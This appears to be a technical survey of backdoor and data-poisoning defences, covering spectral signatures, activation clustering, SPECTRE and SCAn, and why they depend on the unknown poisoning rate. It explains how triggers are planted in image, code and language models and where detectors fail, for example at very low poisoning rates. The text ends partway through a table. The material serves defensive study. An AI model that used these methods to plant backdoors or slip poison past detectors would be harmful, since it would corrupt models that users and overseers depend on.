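# Detecting backdoor triggers one input at a time when the poisoning rate is unknown

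## What is a backdoored model, and what does its defender not know?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it does what the attacker wants. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker puts altered examples (poisoned samples) into the training data. A defender who wants to detect inputs that contain the trigger (triggered inputs) generally does not know what the trigger looks like, how much of the training data the attacker altered, or how often the attacker will use the trigger.

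An early experiment shows how few poisoned images are needed to backdoor a model. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) took images from one class, such as aeroplanes, drew a small mark on each (a single pixel, an X or an L), labelled them as another class, such as birds, and added 250 of them to the training set. An ordinary image classifier trained on this mixture classified 92–93% of unmarked test images correctly, matching a classifier trained on clean data. It also put around 90% of the marked test images into the attacker's class. This percentage is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The ASR varied with the mark and the pair of classes, from 74% to 99.8% in the main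 results, and the weakest trigger needed 500 poisoned images to reach about 90%.

The classifier learns to associate the mark with "bird" because every training image that carries the mark has that label. It still learns the ordinary task from the clean images. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) points out that the backdoor stays dormant on any test set that lacks the trigger, so accuracy on held-out data cannot reveal it.

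A backdoor attack doesn't need wrong labels either. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, so someone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

Language models are vulnerable to the same attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then the trigger, then random tokens (the word fragments these models read and write). Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text without it when the training text included 250 of these documents, but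 the attack failed with 100.

### Three places to look

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they operate on the training set, on the finished model, or on each input that reaches the model in use. Which of these a defender can use depends on how the backdoor got in. Gao and colleagues list six routes, including data collection, outsourced training and pretrained models from a third party. If the attacker only contributed data, whoever trains the model can examine the whole training set, but if the attacker did the training, the user has never seen that set and has only the model and its inputs to work with.

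The training set gives a defender the most to work with, because the defender has every example with its label and can train a model on them and study how it treats them. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assumes this access. Its defender does not know whether the data are poisoned, what proportion is poisoned, what the trigger is or which class it targets, but can look for a deviation that many examples of one class share. On each of three image datasets, the method flagged on average more than 99.5% of the poisoned samples and less than 2% of the clean ones.

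A defender given a finished model has its weights, or can at least query it, and must decide whether it contains a backdoor. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) prefers inspecting the model to auditing inputs because the inspection is needed only once, although it often takes more expertise and computing. The defender may have to inspect the model without any clean or triggered samples, as in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), where the defender can only query the network's head, its final part, to decide whether the model has a backdoor and which class it targets. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) treats detecting backdoored models and detecting triggered samples as separate problems. In practice, a user who learns that a model has a backdoor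 still cannot tell which inputs carry the trigger.

At deployment, the defender must judge the current input before the model's answer takes effect. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for GUI agents, models that operate a phone or computer by reading the screen and clicking. The other information available to the defender varies widely. *IDEA* assumes access to the weights and a small set of clean steps, but no example of an attack. In *ODPure* (2026), which protects object detectors, the defender can query the model and see its outputs, but has no training data and must judge from the current input alone. In *STEP* (2026), which protects audio models, each query returns only a predicted label, without confidence scores.

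Offline detection judges a collection of unlabelled inputs together, where "unlabelled" means that nobody has marked them as clean or poisoned. The method of Yang and colleagues, for example, looks at all the training images of a class before it flags any. Offline methods can therefore exploit similarities between poisoned samples. Online detection judges each input when it arrives, before any later input is available, so it may have only one triggered input to work with. For example, the detector of Kou and colleagues allows or blocks a click before the agent makes it.

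### How much poison, and how often the trigger

The poisoning rate, written ε, is the share of training data that is poisoned:

ε = poisoned samples / (poisoned samples + clean samples)

The poisoning rate depends on which images are counted in the denominator. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 250 poisoned images among 50,250 make a rate of 0.5% of the whole dataset. Within the class "bird" they are 250 among 5,250, or 4.8%, which Tran and colleagues report as 5% because they divide by the 5,000 original images. The literature uses both conventions, sometimes under the same name. In their 2021 overview, Guo and colleagues use "poisoning ratio" and the letter α for the share of the whole dataset. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) uses the same term and letter for the share of the target class. Two papers can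 therefore report rates that differ tenfold for the same poisoned dataset.

Trigger prevalence, written π, is the share of deployment traffic that carries the trigger. Suppose the CIFAR-10 classifier runs in a service that handles ten million images a day, and the attacker submits ten that carry the trigger. Then π is one in a million, while ε is still 5% of the target class, 50,000 times as high. If the attacker sends nothing the next day, π is zero. If the same classifier also runs in a small service with 1,000 requests a day, and 500 of them are the attacker's triggered images, π there is 50%. The training data are the same in all three cases, so ε is also the same. Prevalence matters to the defender because it affects how many alarms are false, and the defender cannot infer it from ε.

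A defender can't guess ε from the poisoning rate attackers need, because successful attacks cover too wide a range. The table gives poisoning rates as shares of the whole training set. The figures come from the 2021 overview by Guo and colleagues, except those for the small mark on CIFAR-10.

| Task and trigger | Poisoning rate (whole dataset) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, pattern of pixels | 10% | over 99% |
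| CIFAR-10, pattern in the lowest-order bits of the image | 4% | 96.6% |
| Traffic signs, near-invisible perturbation | 1.7–4.7% | about 90% |
| Handwritten digits, a "4" in a computer font | 1.4% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small mark (Tran and colleagues) | 0.5% | about 90% |
| Faces, black-framed glasses | about 0.01% | over 90% |

Poisoning rates for language models can be much lower. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, totaling about 420,000 tokens, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for their 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for their 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked equally well on both because success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. The same 250 documents give a lower ε in a larger corpus, so even a defender who could prove that a backdoor exists would learn very little about ε.

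Recent work on cleaning training data treats the poisoning rate as unknown. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume the defender knows neither the number of poisoned samples nor the kind of attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) concludes that, because the rate is unknown, the share of data to remove must be determined separately for each corpus. Older methods often require the number of poisoned samples in advance. For example, the detection algorithm of Tran and colleagues takes an upper bound on that number as an input.

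The prevalence of triggered inputs is even harder to know. The attacker decides when to activate the backdoor and may wait until the model has a long record of good behaviour. The defender cannot measure prevalence from past traffic, because counting the triggered inputs would require the detector they are trying to build.

### What a detector works with, and how to score it

Many detectors compare representations, the vectors of internal activations that a model computes for its inputs, rather than the raw inputs. In Kou and colleagues' GUI agent, for example, the representation of a step is a list of 2,048 numbers from the last layer, taken just before the agent produces its action.

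Most detectors also need a trusted set, a small collection of inputs that the defender knows to be clean. Yang and colleagues use 30 images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which studies language models, assumes that the defender has only a private clean test set. Han and colleagues found that earlier defences assume trusted sets of 100 to 10,000 examples, and they doubt that such sets are as clean as their owners believe. They cite experiments by Zeng and colleagues in which five defences collapsed once less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned; for one of them, a single poisoned image among 100 pushed performance below random guessing. Human inspection is a weak safeguard, since 48 professional annotators in the same work missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered an image slightly and left its label correct.

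Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 triggered inputs and 10,000 clean ones. If it flags 950 of the triggered inputs, its true-positive rate (TPR) is 95%. If it also flags 100 of the clean ones, its false-positive rate (FPR) is 1%. The defender usually chooses the highest acceptable FPR first, written α, and then sets the alarm threshold to stay within it. Kou and colleagues set α to 1%.

The third number, AUROC, summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless when it is allowed to flag only a few clean inputs. For example, if every triggered input scores above 95% of clean inputs but below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that flags only 1% of clean inputs is higher than every triggered input's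 score, so the TPR is zero.

The fourth number, ASR, measures how often the attack succeeds. If 900 of the 1,000 triggered inputs produce the attacker's result, the ASR is 90%. The test excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because classifying a bird as a bird doesn't show that the trigger worked. The choice of test inputs also affects TPR. Kou and colleagues count a triggered step as a positive only if the agent carried out the attacker's action, which happened on 858 of 1,000 steps for one of their attacks. Detecting all 1,000 triggered steps would be a different task.

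False positives need similar care. Guo and colleagues (2023) report the false positive rate separately for clean datasets, the untouched classes of a poisoned dataset, and the poisoned class itself. Many evaluations are less thorough. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* criticises tests that use only backdoored models and omit false positives on clean ones, although a given model is more likely to be clean.

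### Where published defences sit

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count, covering 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training, 33% during it, and fewer than 5% before it or in a combination of stages. Of the eight post-training defences that the reviewers selected for their own experiments, only two run while the model is in use; the others inspect or repair it offline.

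These defences often make generous assumptions about the defender's resources. A clean holdout set is standard. Many methods also need auxiliary models, which the defender may have to train from scratch, and some need poisoned data, so the defender must already have examples of the attack. Abad and colleagues consider access to clean training data unrealistic for someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository. They think it more reasonable to assume that the defender has similar data that was not used to train the model.

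The tests are narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 58% were tested against an attacker who knew of the defence and adapted to it. The usual poisoning rates are 1% and 5%, and only 5% of the papers include a rate as low as 0.5%. Even 1% is about 6,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

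A defence's performance at one poisoning rate is a poor guide to its performance at another. Abad and colleagues reran defences on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, using each defence's default settings and averaging over several attacks and networks. With Tran and colleagues' offline method, the ASR was 41% when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned and 95% when 20% was poisoned. With Scale-Up, which judges inputs online, the ASR rose from 49% to 84% between the same two rates. Part of the increase probably comes from the attacks, which tend to be more effective when more of the data is poisoned. But a defender who does not know ε cannot tell which of these figures applies.

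## How do clustering defences separate poisoned data from clean data?

Clustering defences look for a second group of samples hidden inside one class. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the class "bird" contains 5,000 birds and 250 marked aeroplanes, and the backdoored classifier labels them all "bird". *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains that the classifier relies on the features of birds for the clean samples, but on the features of the original class plus the trigger for the poisoned ones. Clean and poisoned samples should therefore have representations that form two separate groups. The four algorithms below all assume this, but differ in how they find the groups and how they decide that one of them is poisoned.

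Poisoned and clean samples are much harder to separate by their raw pixels than by the network's representations of them. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the raw images sorted only 58.6% of samples correctly into clean and poisoned. Clustering the representations raised this to 99.97%. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that training pushes the network to amplify the trigger because it is a strong clue to the label.

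They measured the effect on the shape of a class using singular values, each of which measures how far a set of vectors spreads in one direction. Adding marked aeroplanes to the birds raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second largest only from 1,116 to 1,207. Adding marked cars to the cats raised the largest from 1,017 to 1,884.

Clustering defences can work even when the clean data in a class forms groups of its own. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and planted marked cars in it. Their method still removed every poisoned car. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 and still sorted 99.9% of samples correctly. They suggest that a network doesn't need to tell a 7 from an 8 when both share a label, but must learn to tell the target class from the class the poison came from.

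### Scoring along the direction of greatest spread

The method of Tran and colleagues, spectral signatures, gives each sample a score and removes those with the highest scores:

1. Train the classifier on the whole training set, poison included.
2. For each class, compute the representation R(x) of every sample, and subtract the class mean m.
3. Find the direction v in which the centred representations spread most, their top singular vector.
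4. Score each sample by its squared projection on that direction, τ = ((R(x) − m) · v)².
5. Remove the 1.5 × b samples with the highest scores from each class.
6. Retrain the classifier from scratch on the remaining samples.

The number b is the defender's upper bound on how many samples the attacker poisoned. Tran and colleagues write it as ε, although it is a count, not a rate.

Centring works because the poisoned group is small. With 5,000 clean samples and 250 poisoned ones, the class mean lies 1/21 of the way from the clean centre to the poisoned centre. So the poisoned centre is 20 times as far from the mean as the clean centre, and its squared distance is 400 times as large. If the gap between the groups is large enough relative to the spread within them, v points roughly along the gap and the poisoned samples get the highest scores.

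Steps 1 to 4 rank the samples without using the bound b, so the ranking is the same whatever the defender believes about the attack. Step 5 uses b to set how far down the ranking to cut. The factor of 1.5 leaves some room for clean samples that rank above poisoned ones.

In the eight main attacks with 250 poisoned images, the removal missed between 0 and 57 of them. Even with 57 left, the retrained classifier put only 2.0% of marked test images into the attacker's class, against 1.2% for a classifier trained without poisoned images. The removal can therefore work without catching every poisoned image. Researchers still use the method as a standard test for new attacks, as in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026).

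### Splitting the class in two

Activation clustering, the method of Chen and colleagues, divides each class into two clusters and then checks whether one of them is poison. Before clustering, it reduces the activations of the last hidden layer to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. The reduction is necessary because distances between points become less informative in very many dimensions. Using six or fourteen dimensions gave about the same results.

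The clustering algorithm, 2-means, starts with two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In the experiments, more than 99% of the poisoned samples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones. For example, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. 2-means split the reviews labelled negative into clusters of 4,798 and 479, and the signature was among the main topics of the smaller cluster.

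But 2-means returns two clusters for every class, poisoned or not. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to judge them.

The method that takes the least computation is to compare the clusters' sizes. If the defender expects the attacker to have poisoned at most p% of a class, a cluster with less than p% of the samples is suspect. In one test, the ten clean classes tended to split roughly in half, though the most uneven split was 30/70. A class of warning signs in which 30% of the samples were poisoned split almost the same way, 29/71. A 35% cut-off would have flagged two of the clean classes, and a 20% cut-off would have missed the poisoned warning signs.

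The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data. For each sample, it takes the average distance to the other cluster minus the average distance to its own, and divides by the larger of the two. A class's score is the average over its samples, and a high score suggests two real groups. The defender then treats the smaller cluster as poison, assuming the attacker poisoned less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues recommend a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15, or one based on trusted data if available. No single cut-off worked for all their classes, because clean classes scored up to 0.11 and two of the ten poisoned ones scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

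The most accurate test, exclusionary reclassification, does not depend on cluster size or the poisoning rate. The defender removes a suspect cluster, trains a new model without it, and has that model classify the removed samples. Most samples from a clean cluster should keep their labels, while most from a poisoned cluster should get the label of their original class. The defender divides the number of samples that keep their label by the number assigned to the most common other class, and flags the cluster if the ratio is below 1. Poisoned clusters had ratios of at most 0.13, and clean ones had ratios of at least 3.5.

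This accuracy requires another round of training for each suspect cluster. It also depends on the poisoned samples having wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, a new model could well give the removed images the labels they already had, and the cluster would pass as clean.

All these results come from heavy poisoning. Poisoned data made up about 10% to 33% of the target class, compared with 4.8% of the class "bird". On traffic signs, Chen and colleagues couldn't plant a working backdoor with 10% poisoning or less.

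### Allowing for natural variation

Spectral signatures can fail when clean samples vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose the 5,000 clean birds have a standard deviation of 10 along direction A, perhaps because their backgrounds vary, and 1 along direction B. The 250 poisoned aeroplanes have the same spread, but their mean is 5 units away along B. The variance of the mixed class is 100 along A and only about 2.1 along B, so the top singular vector points along A, where the two groups look the same.

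*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) solves this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, whitening divides coordinates along A by 10 and leaves those along B unchanged. The mixed class then has a variance of 1 along A but still 2.1 along B, so the poison stands out. A whitened sample's distance from the clean mean is called its Mahalanobis distance, and it is measured in units of the clean samples' spread in each direction.

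The difficulty is that whitening requires the mean and covariance of the clean samples, and the defender doesn't know which samples are clean. (The covariance is a matrix that records the spread in every direction.) The covariance of the whole class is no substitute, because whitening with it makes the variance 1 in every direction, including B, and so hides the poison again. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate, one that a small share of bad samples cannot move far:

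1. Centre the class and project it onto its k directions of greatest spread. In the CIFAR-10 tests the representations had 4,096 dimensions and each class only 5,000 clean samples, too few to estimate a full covariance robustly.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance, given an assumed poisoning rate ε. The estimator looks for a quantity that varies more than it would in normally distributed data, discards the most extreme samples, and repeats. It stops when contamination at the rate ε could explain the remaining excess.
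3. Whiten every sample with these estimates.
4. Give each sample a quantum entropy score.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples.

The quantum entropy score is a weighted average of a sample's squared coordinates, with more weight on directions in which the whitened class still varies too much. If λ is the variance in one direction and λ_max the largest in any, that direction's weight is

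w = exp(β(λ − 1) / (λ_max − 1))

and a sample with coordinates z₁ to z_k has the score

(w₁z₁² + … + w_k z_k²) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

The constant β controls how heavily the score weights the unusual directions, and Hayase and colleagues set it to 4. In the example, direction B has the largest variance and gets a weight of e⁴, about 55, while direction A gets a weight of 1. B therefore accounts for 98% of the total weight.

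If β were 0, every direction would count equally, and the score would be the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by k. If β were very large, only the top direction would count. Hayase and colleagues found attacks that defeat each extreme. When 62 poisoned images were divided among three different marks, the poison stood out in a single direction, and the plain distance diluted that signal by averaging it with all the others. When 500 images shared one mark, the top direction was 36 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned groups, and projecting onto it alone failed to separate them.

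The assumed rate also affects the choice of k. The algorithm tries many values of k, and for each one it removes the suspected samples and whitens the class with the covariance of the remaining samples. It keeps the k that gives the highest average score. It then finds the target class by comparing the highest average score of each class. This picked the right class in every test where the attack success rate was above 33%.

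In one test, Hayase and colleagues placed a coloured pixel on 250 pictures of trucks and labelled them "deer". Each method could remove 375 samples. SPECTRE removed 249 of the 250 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed 103, and activation clustering removed 54, even though the researchers identified the cluster with more poison for it. SPECTRE did worse without its robust covariance estimate, removing 203 poisoned images when it whitened the data with the ordinary covariance and 131 when it skipped whitening. When the attack used three different pixels, each on a third of the 250 images, SPECTRE removed 245 with the robust estimate, 119 with the ordinary covariance and none without whitening. The number of removals was based on the true number of poisoned samples, which favours all the methods in one respect.

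*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) later gave the approach a theoretical justification. In federated learning, many participants train a model together without sharing their data, and the defender filters out participants instead of samples. If clean and poisoned representations both follow normal distributions and their means are far enough apart, filtering can cut the poisoned share from ε to a constant times ε³. The algorithm in the proof still needs an estimated upper bound on the malicious share, and removes 1.5 times that share of participants.

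### Comparing one group with two

All three methods described so far work best when the trigger dominates the representation. An attacker can prevent this with a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on inputs from certain classes. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) plants one by adding two kinds of images containing the trigger to the training set. Attack images come from the source class and carry the attacker's label. Cover images come from other classes and keep their correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears with source-class content.

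On a dataset of traffic signs, attack images made up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%. The trigger worked on 97% of images from the source class and 12% of images from other classes. Adding more cover images reduced the 12% to about 5%. The representations of poisoned and clean samples now overlapped, at least in the two directions of greatest spread. To catch 95% of the infected classes, activation clustering also had to flag 77.5% of the clean classes.

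The method that Tang and colleagues propose, SCAn, learns from other classes what normal variation looks like. It treats a representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

The first part, μ, is the identity of the class, such as whose face is in a photograph. The second, e, is the variation within the class, such as pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class. It can then measure the variation on trusted images and use it to examine any class:

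1. Estimate two covariance matrices from the trusted set, one for the differences between classes and one for the variation within them. The procedure alternates between splitting each representation into its two parts and recomputing the matrices from those parts.
2. Fit one group to each class of the training set, with a single identity μ.
3. Fit two groups to the same class. Assign the samples to the groups at random, estimate an identity for each group, reassign every sample to the group that fits it better, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
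4. Calculate how much better two groups fit than one.
5. Flag the class if this improvement is abnormally large compared with the other classes.

Step 4 is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each description. Both descriptions use the same within-class covariance, so the ratio reduces to a difference in squared Mahalanobis distances:

J = Σ [d(r, μ)² − d(r, μⱼ)²]

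Here d is the Mahalanobis distance and μⱼ is the identity of the group to which the sample belongs.

The defender needs to compare J with its values for other classes because two groups always fit the data better than one, so even a clean class can have a large J. In the earlier example, where the poison lies five standard deviations from the clean samples, separating the 250 poisoned samples from the 5,000 clean ones gives a J of about 5,950. Splitting 5,250 clean samples down the middle gives a J of about 3,340.

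SCAn first rescales J to account for the number of parameters in the model. It then subtracts the median over all classes and divides by a measure of how far classes typically lie from that median. It flags a class if the result exceeds e², about 7.4. Medians work here because a few infected classes barely affect them, but only while most classes are clean.

SCAn does not use the poisoning rate. With a trusted set of 1,000 images, it caught 95% of the infected classes in the traffic-sign test while flagging 0.15% of the clean ones. A trusted set of 0.3% of the dataset was enough against a single source-specific backdoor, and the method still worked when up to 17% of the images in the trusted set were contaminated. An attacker can force the defender to use a larger trusted set by targeting many classes at once. With 1% of the data as the trusted set, SCAn began to miss infected classes when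 there were eight or more triggers, and it needed 18% to handle attacks on 21 of the 43 classes.

The assumption that classes share the same variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs, but less so for unusually mixed classes. In a face dataset, the classes for people pictured both as babies and as adults scored higher than other clean classes, though well below the infected ones. SCAn also needs enough poisoned samples to form a group. When Tang and colleagues ran it on one input at a time, it needed about 50 attack images before it could reliably detect more.

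### Where a rate, a batch or a trusted set enters

The table shows where each algorithm uses information that it cannot get from a single sample.

| Method | Assumed rate, number or cut-off | Batch | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Bound b on the number of poisoned samples, in the removal step | The whole class, for the mean and the top direction | None |
| Activation clustering, judged by size | Largest expected share p, in the rule that flags a cluster | The whole class, for 2-means | None |
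| Activation clustering, judged by silhouette | Score cut-off of 0.10–0.15; poison assumed to be less than half of the class | The whole class, for 2-means and the score | Optional, to set the cut-off |
| Activation clustering, judged by reclassification | Ratio cut-off of 1; no rate | The whole class for 2-means, and the rest of the training set for the new model | None |
| SPECTRE | Rate ε, in the robust estimate, the choice of k and the removal step | The whole class, and every class if the target is unknown | None |
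| SCAn | Cut-off of e² for the comparison between classes; no rate | The whole class, and the other classes for comparison | Required, for the two covariance matrices |

Only SCAn and activation clustering with the silhouette or reclassification test can classify the data as clean without an assumed poisoning rate. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE rank the samples and remove a number fixed in advance, so even with a perfect ranking, a wrong guess at the rate can leave poisoned samples in or remove clean ones.

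The next table is for the earlier class of 5,250 samples, assuming that all 250 poisoned samples rank above all the clean ones. Its last row instead shows a class of 5,000 samples with no poison.

| Assumed bound | Removed | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples lost | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 250 | 375 | 0 | 125 | 100% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,250 | 100% | 25% |
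| 250, class without poison | 375 | 0 | 375 | – | 7.5% |

With a bound of 100, 100 poisoned samples remain, which may be enough to keep the backdoor working. In Hayase and colleagues' tests with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, the attack success rate was 33% with 62 poisoned images and 63% with 125. Other triggers are weaker at such numbers, as in the attack that left 57 images in Tran and colleagues' experiment.

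Spectral signatures removes clean samples from every class, and it removes more of them when the defender sets the bound on poisoned samples too high. With a bound of 250, it removes 3,750 samples from the ten classes of CIFAR-10, of which 3,500 are clean, or 7% of the original dataset. This did little harm in Tran and colleagues' experiments, where the retrained classifiers still labelled more than 92% of ordinary test images correctly. With a bound of 1,000, it would remove 14,750 clean samples, almost 30% of the dataset. The method removes as many samples from a clean class as from a poisoned one, so the defender cannot use the number removed to work out whether there was an attack.

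## Why does clustering depend on the poisoning rate?

Clustering and spectral defences look for the effect of poisoned samples on a whole class. The size of that effect depends on ε, which in the formulas below is the poisoned share of one class.

### What poison adds to a class

Suppose the clean samples have mean μ_D and covariance Σ_D, and the poisoned samples have mean μ_W and covariance Σ_W. The gap between the means is Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The mean of the mixed class lies on the line between them, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one. A sample's deviation from the class mean is therefore its deviation from the mean of its own group plus that group's offset. The average squared deviations of the two groups are

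clean: Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ

poisoned: Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

The matrix ΔΔᵀ has spread only along the line between the means. Clean samples make up 1 − ε of the class and poisoned ones ε, so the total weight on ΔΔᵀ is (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε). The covariance of the mixed class is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the natural spread of the two groups. The third is the variance the poison adds along the line between the means, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². In the earlier example of 250 aeroplanes among 5,000 birds, with a gap of 5 units, the poison adds about 1.1, raising the variance in that direction from 1 to 2.1. With 25 aeroplanes, it would add only 0.12, for a total of 1.12.

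At low poisoning rates, the extra variance is almost proportional to the rate ε, but it grows with the square of the distance between the clean and poisoned groups. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many examples, the groups must be ten times as far apart to produce the same extra variance.

### When separation is guaranteed

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when the signature is large enough. It assumes that neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If

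‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then projecting the class onto v, its direction of greatest variance, separates the groups. More precisely, there is a cut-off such that less than a share ε of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie within it. For the class "bird", that allows up to 238 clean images beyond the cut-off and 11 poisoned images within it. So even when the guarantee holds, almost half of the images beyond the cut-off may be clean.

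In the proof, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along the gap between the means, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². Natural spread contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the gap contributes the rest. Under the lemma's condition, v captures at least two-thirds of the squared distance between the means, so the projected means are at least 2σ/√ε apart.

The second step uses Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of each group lies more than σ/√ε from that group's mean. A gap of 2σ/√ε between the two means is wide enough for both margins of σ/√ε.

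The table gives the required distance at three poisoning rates. The last column is calculated for an easier case, in which both groups are normally distributed with variance σ² in every direction and the defender knows the class's covariance exactly.

| Poisoned share of the class | Distance that the lemma requires | Distance that is enough for two such normal distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ | 3.8σ |
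| 0.5% | 35σ | 5.4σ |
| 0.05% | 110σ | 6.8σ |

The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Chebyshev's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution, but normal distributions have far fewer extreme samples. Tran and colleagues also did not try to find the smallest constant that could replace 6. Their version for finite datasets uses 10 and needs more samples as ε falls.

The paper's own data show that the lemma's condition is stricter than necessary. Adding marked aeroplanes moved the mean of the class "bird" by 6.2 units. If there were 500 aeroplanes, as in the paper's plots, ε was 9.1%, and the means of the clean birds and the aeroplanes were about 68 units apart. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 in their widest direction. The gap was therefore about 4σ, half of the 8σ that the lemma requires at this rate, yet the scores separated the groups clearly.

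In the experiments, spectral signatures still missed fewer poisoned images when the poisoning rate was higher. With 250 poisoned images in the target class, the method missed 57, 24, 10 and 7 of them in four of the main attacks. With 500, it missed 7, 0, 3 and 1.

### Too little poison

If an attacker needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples, ε shrinks as the dataset grows, which makes clustering harder. Souly and colleagues report that 250 poisoned documents are enough whatever the size of the corpus. If that holds, the distance that the lemma requires grows with the square root of the number of documents, so a corpus 100 times as large needs a distance ten times as large.

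Poisoned documents make up 0.00016% of their largest model's training text, if clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones. At that share, the lemma requires a distance of about 1,900σ. The calculation for normal distributions gives only 9.5σ, but it assumes that clean text varies equally in every direction. At 9.5σ, the poison adds 0.014% to the variance along the gap, so any direction in which clean text naturally varies slightly more would hide it.

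The defender of an image classifier can search one class at a time, where the poisoned share is higher. Pretraining text has no class labels, so the defender can't narrow the search this way.

Experiments on code models show the effect of much higher poisoning rates. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Python functions. The triggers were dead code or renamed variables, which don't change what the program does, and the attacker wanted them to produce a fixed, reassuring summary. The defence was a version of spectral signatures that scored examples along the k directions of greatest spread instead of only the top one.

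The best number of directions, k, depended on the poisoning rate. When 1% of the training data was poisoned, using 10 to 50 directions cut the ASR to an average of 10.8%, while using one to three left it at 97.8%. Using one to three did slightly better at the higher rates, averaging 76% against 82% at 5% poisoning and 90% against 92% at 10%, but these differences are well within the margins of error. The covariance formula suggests that more directions help at 1% because the poison adds too little variance to reach the top few, so its signature is in lower-ranked directions.

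A defender must choose k without knowing the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues call the assumption of a known rate impractical and conclude that no single configuration works against every attack. In one test with 5% poisoning, the configuration used in earlier studies left the attack success rate (ASR) at 100%, while the best of the 28 alternatives cut it to 4.3%. But they found that alternative by measuring the ASR after retraining, which requires examples of the trigger.

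They also tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a poisoning rate of 1%, citing Souly and colleagues as a reason to focus on low rates. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the attack success rate (ASR) for two triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%, but the ASR for the third trigger stayed at 100%.

### Too much poison

The extra variance ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² is greatest when half of the class is poisoned, so the two groups are easiest to notice then, but the defender can no longer tell which one is the poison.

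Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, measured this on CIFAR-10. The attack stamped a small white square on images from other classes and relabelled them as the target class. The defence was a version of activation clustering that classified clusters by size, with a 35% cut-off. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Poisoned share of the target class | AUROC of spectral signatures | Highest possible AUROC | TPR of clustering |
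|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.934 | 0.96 | 91.6% |
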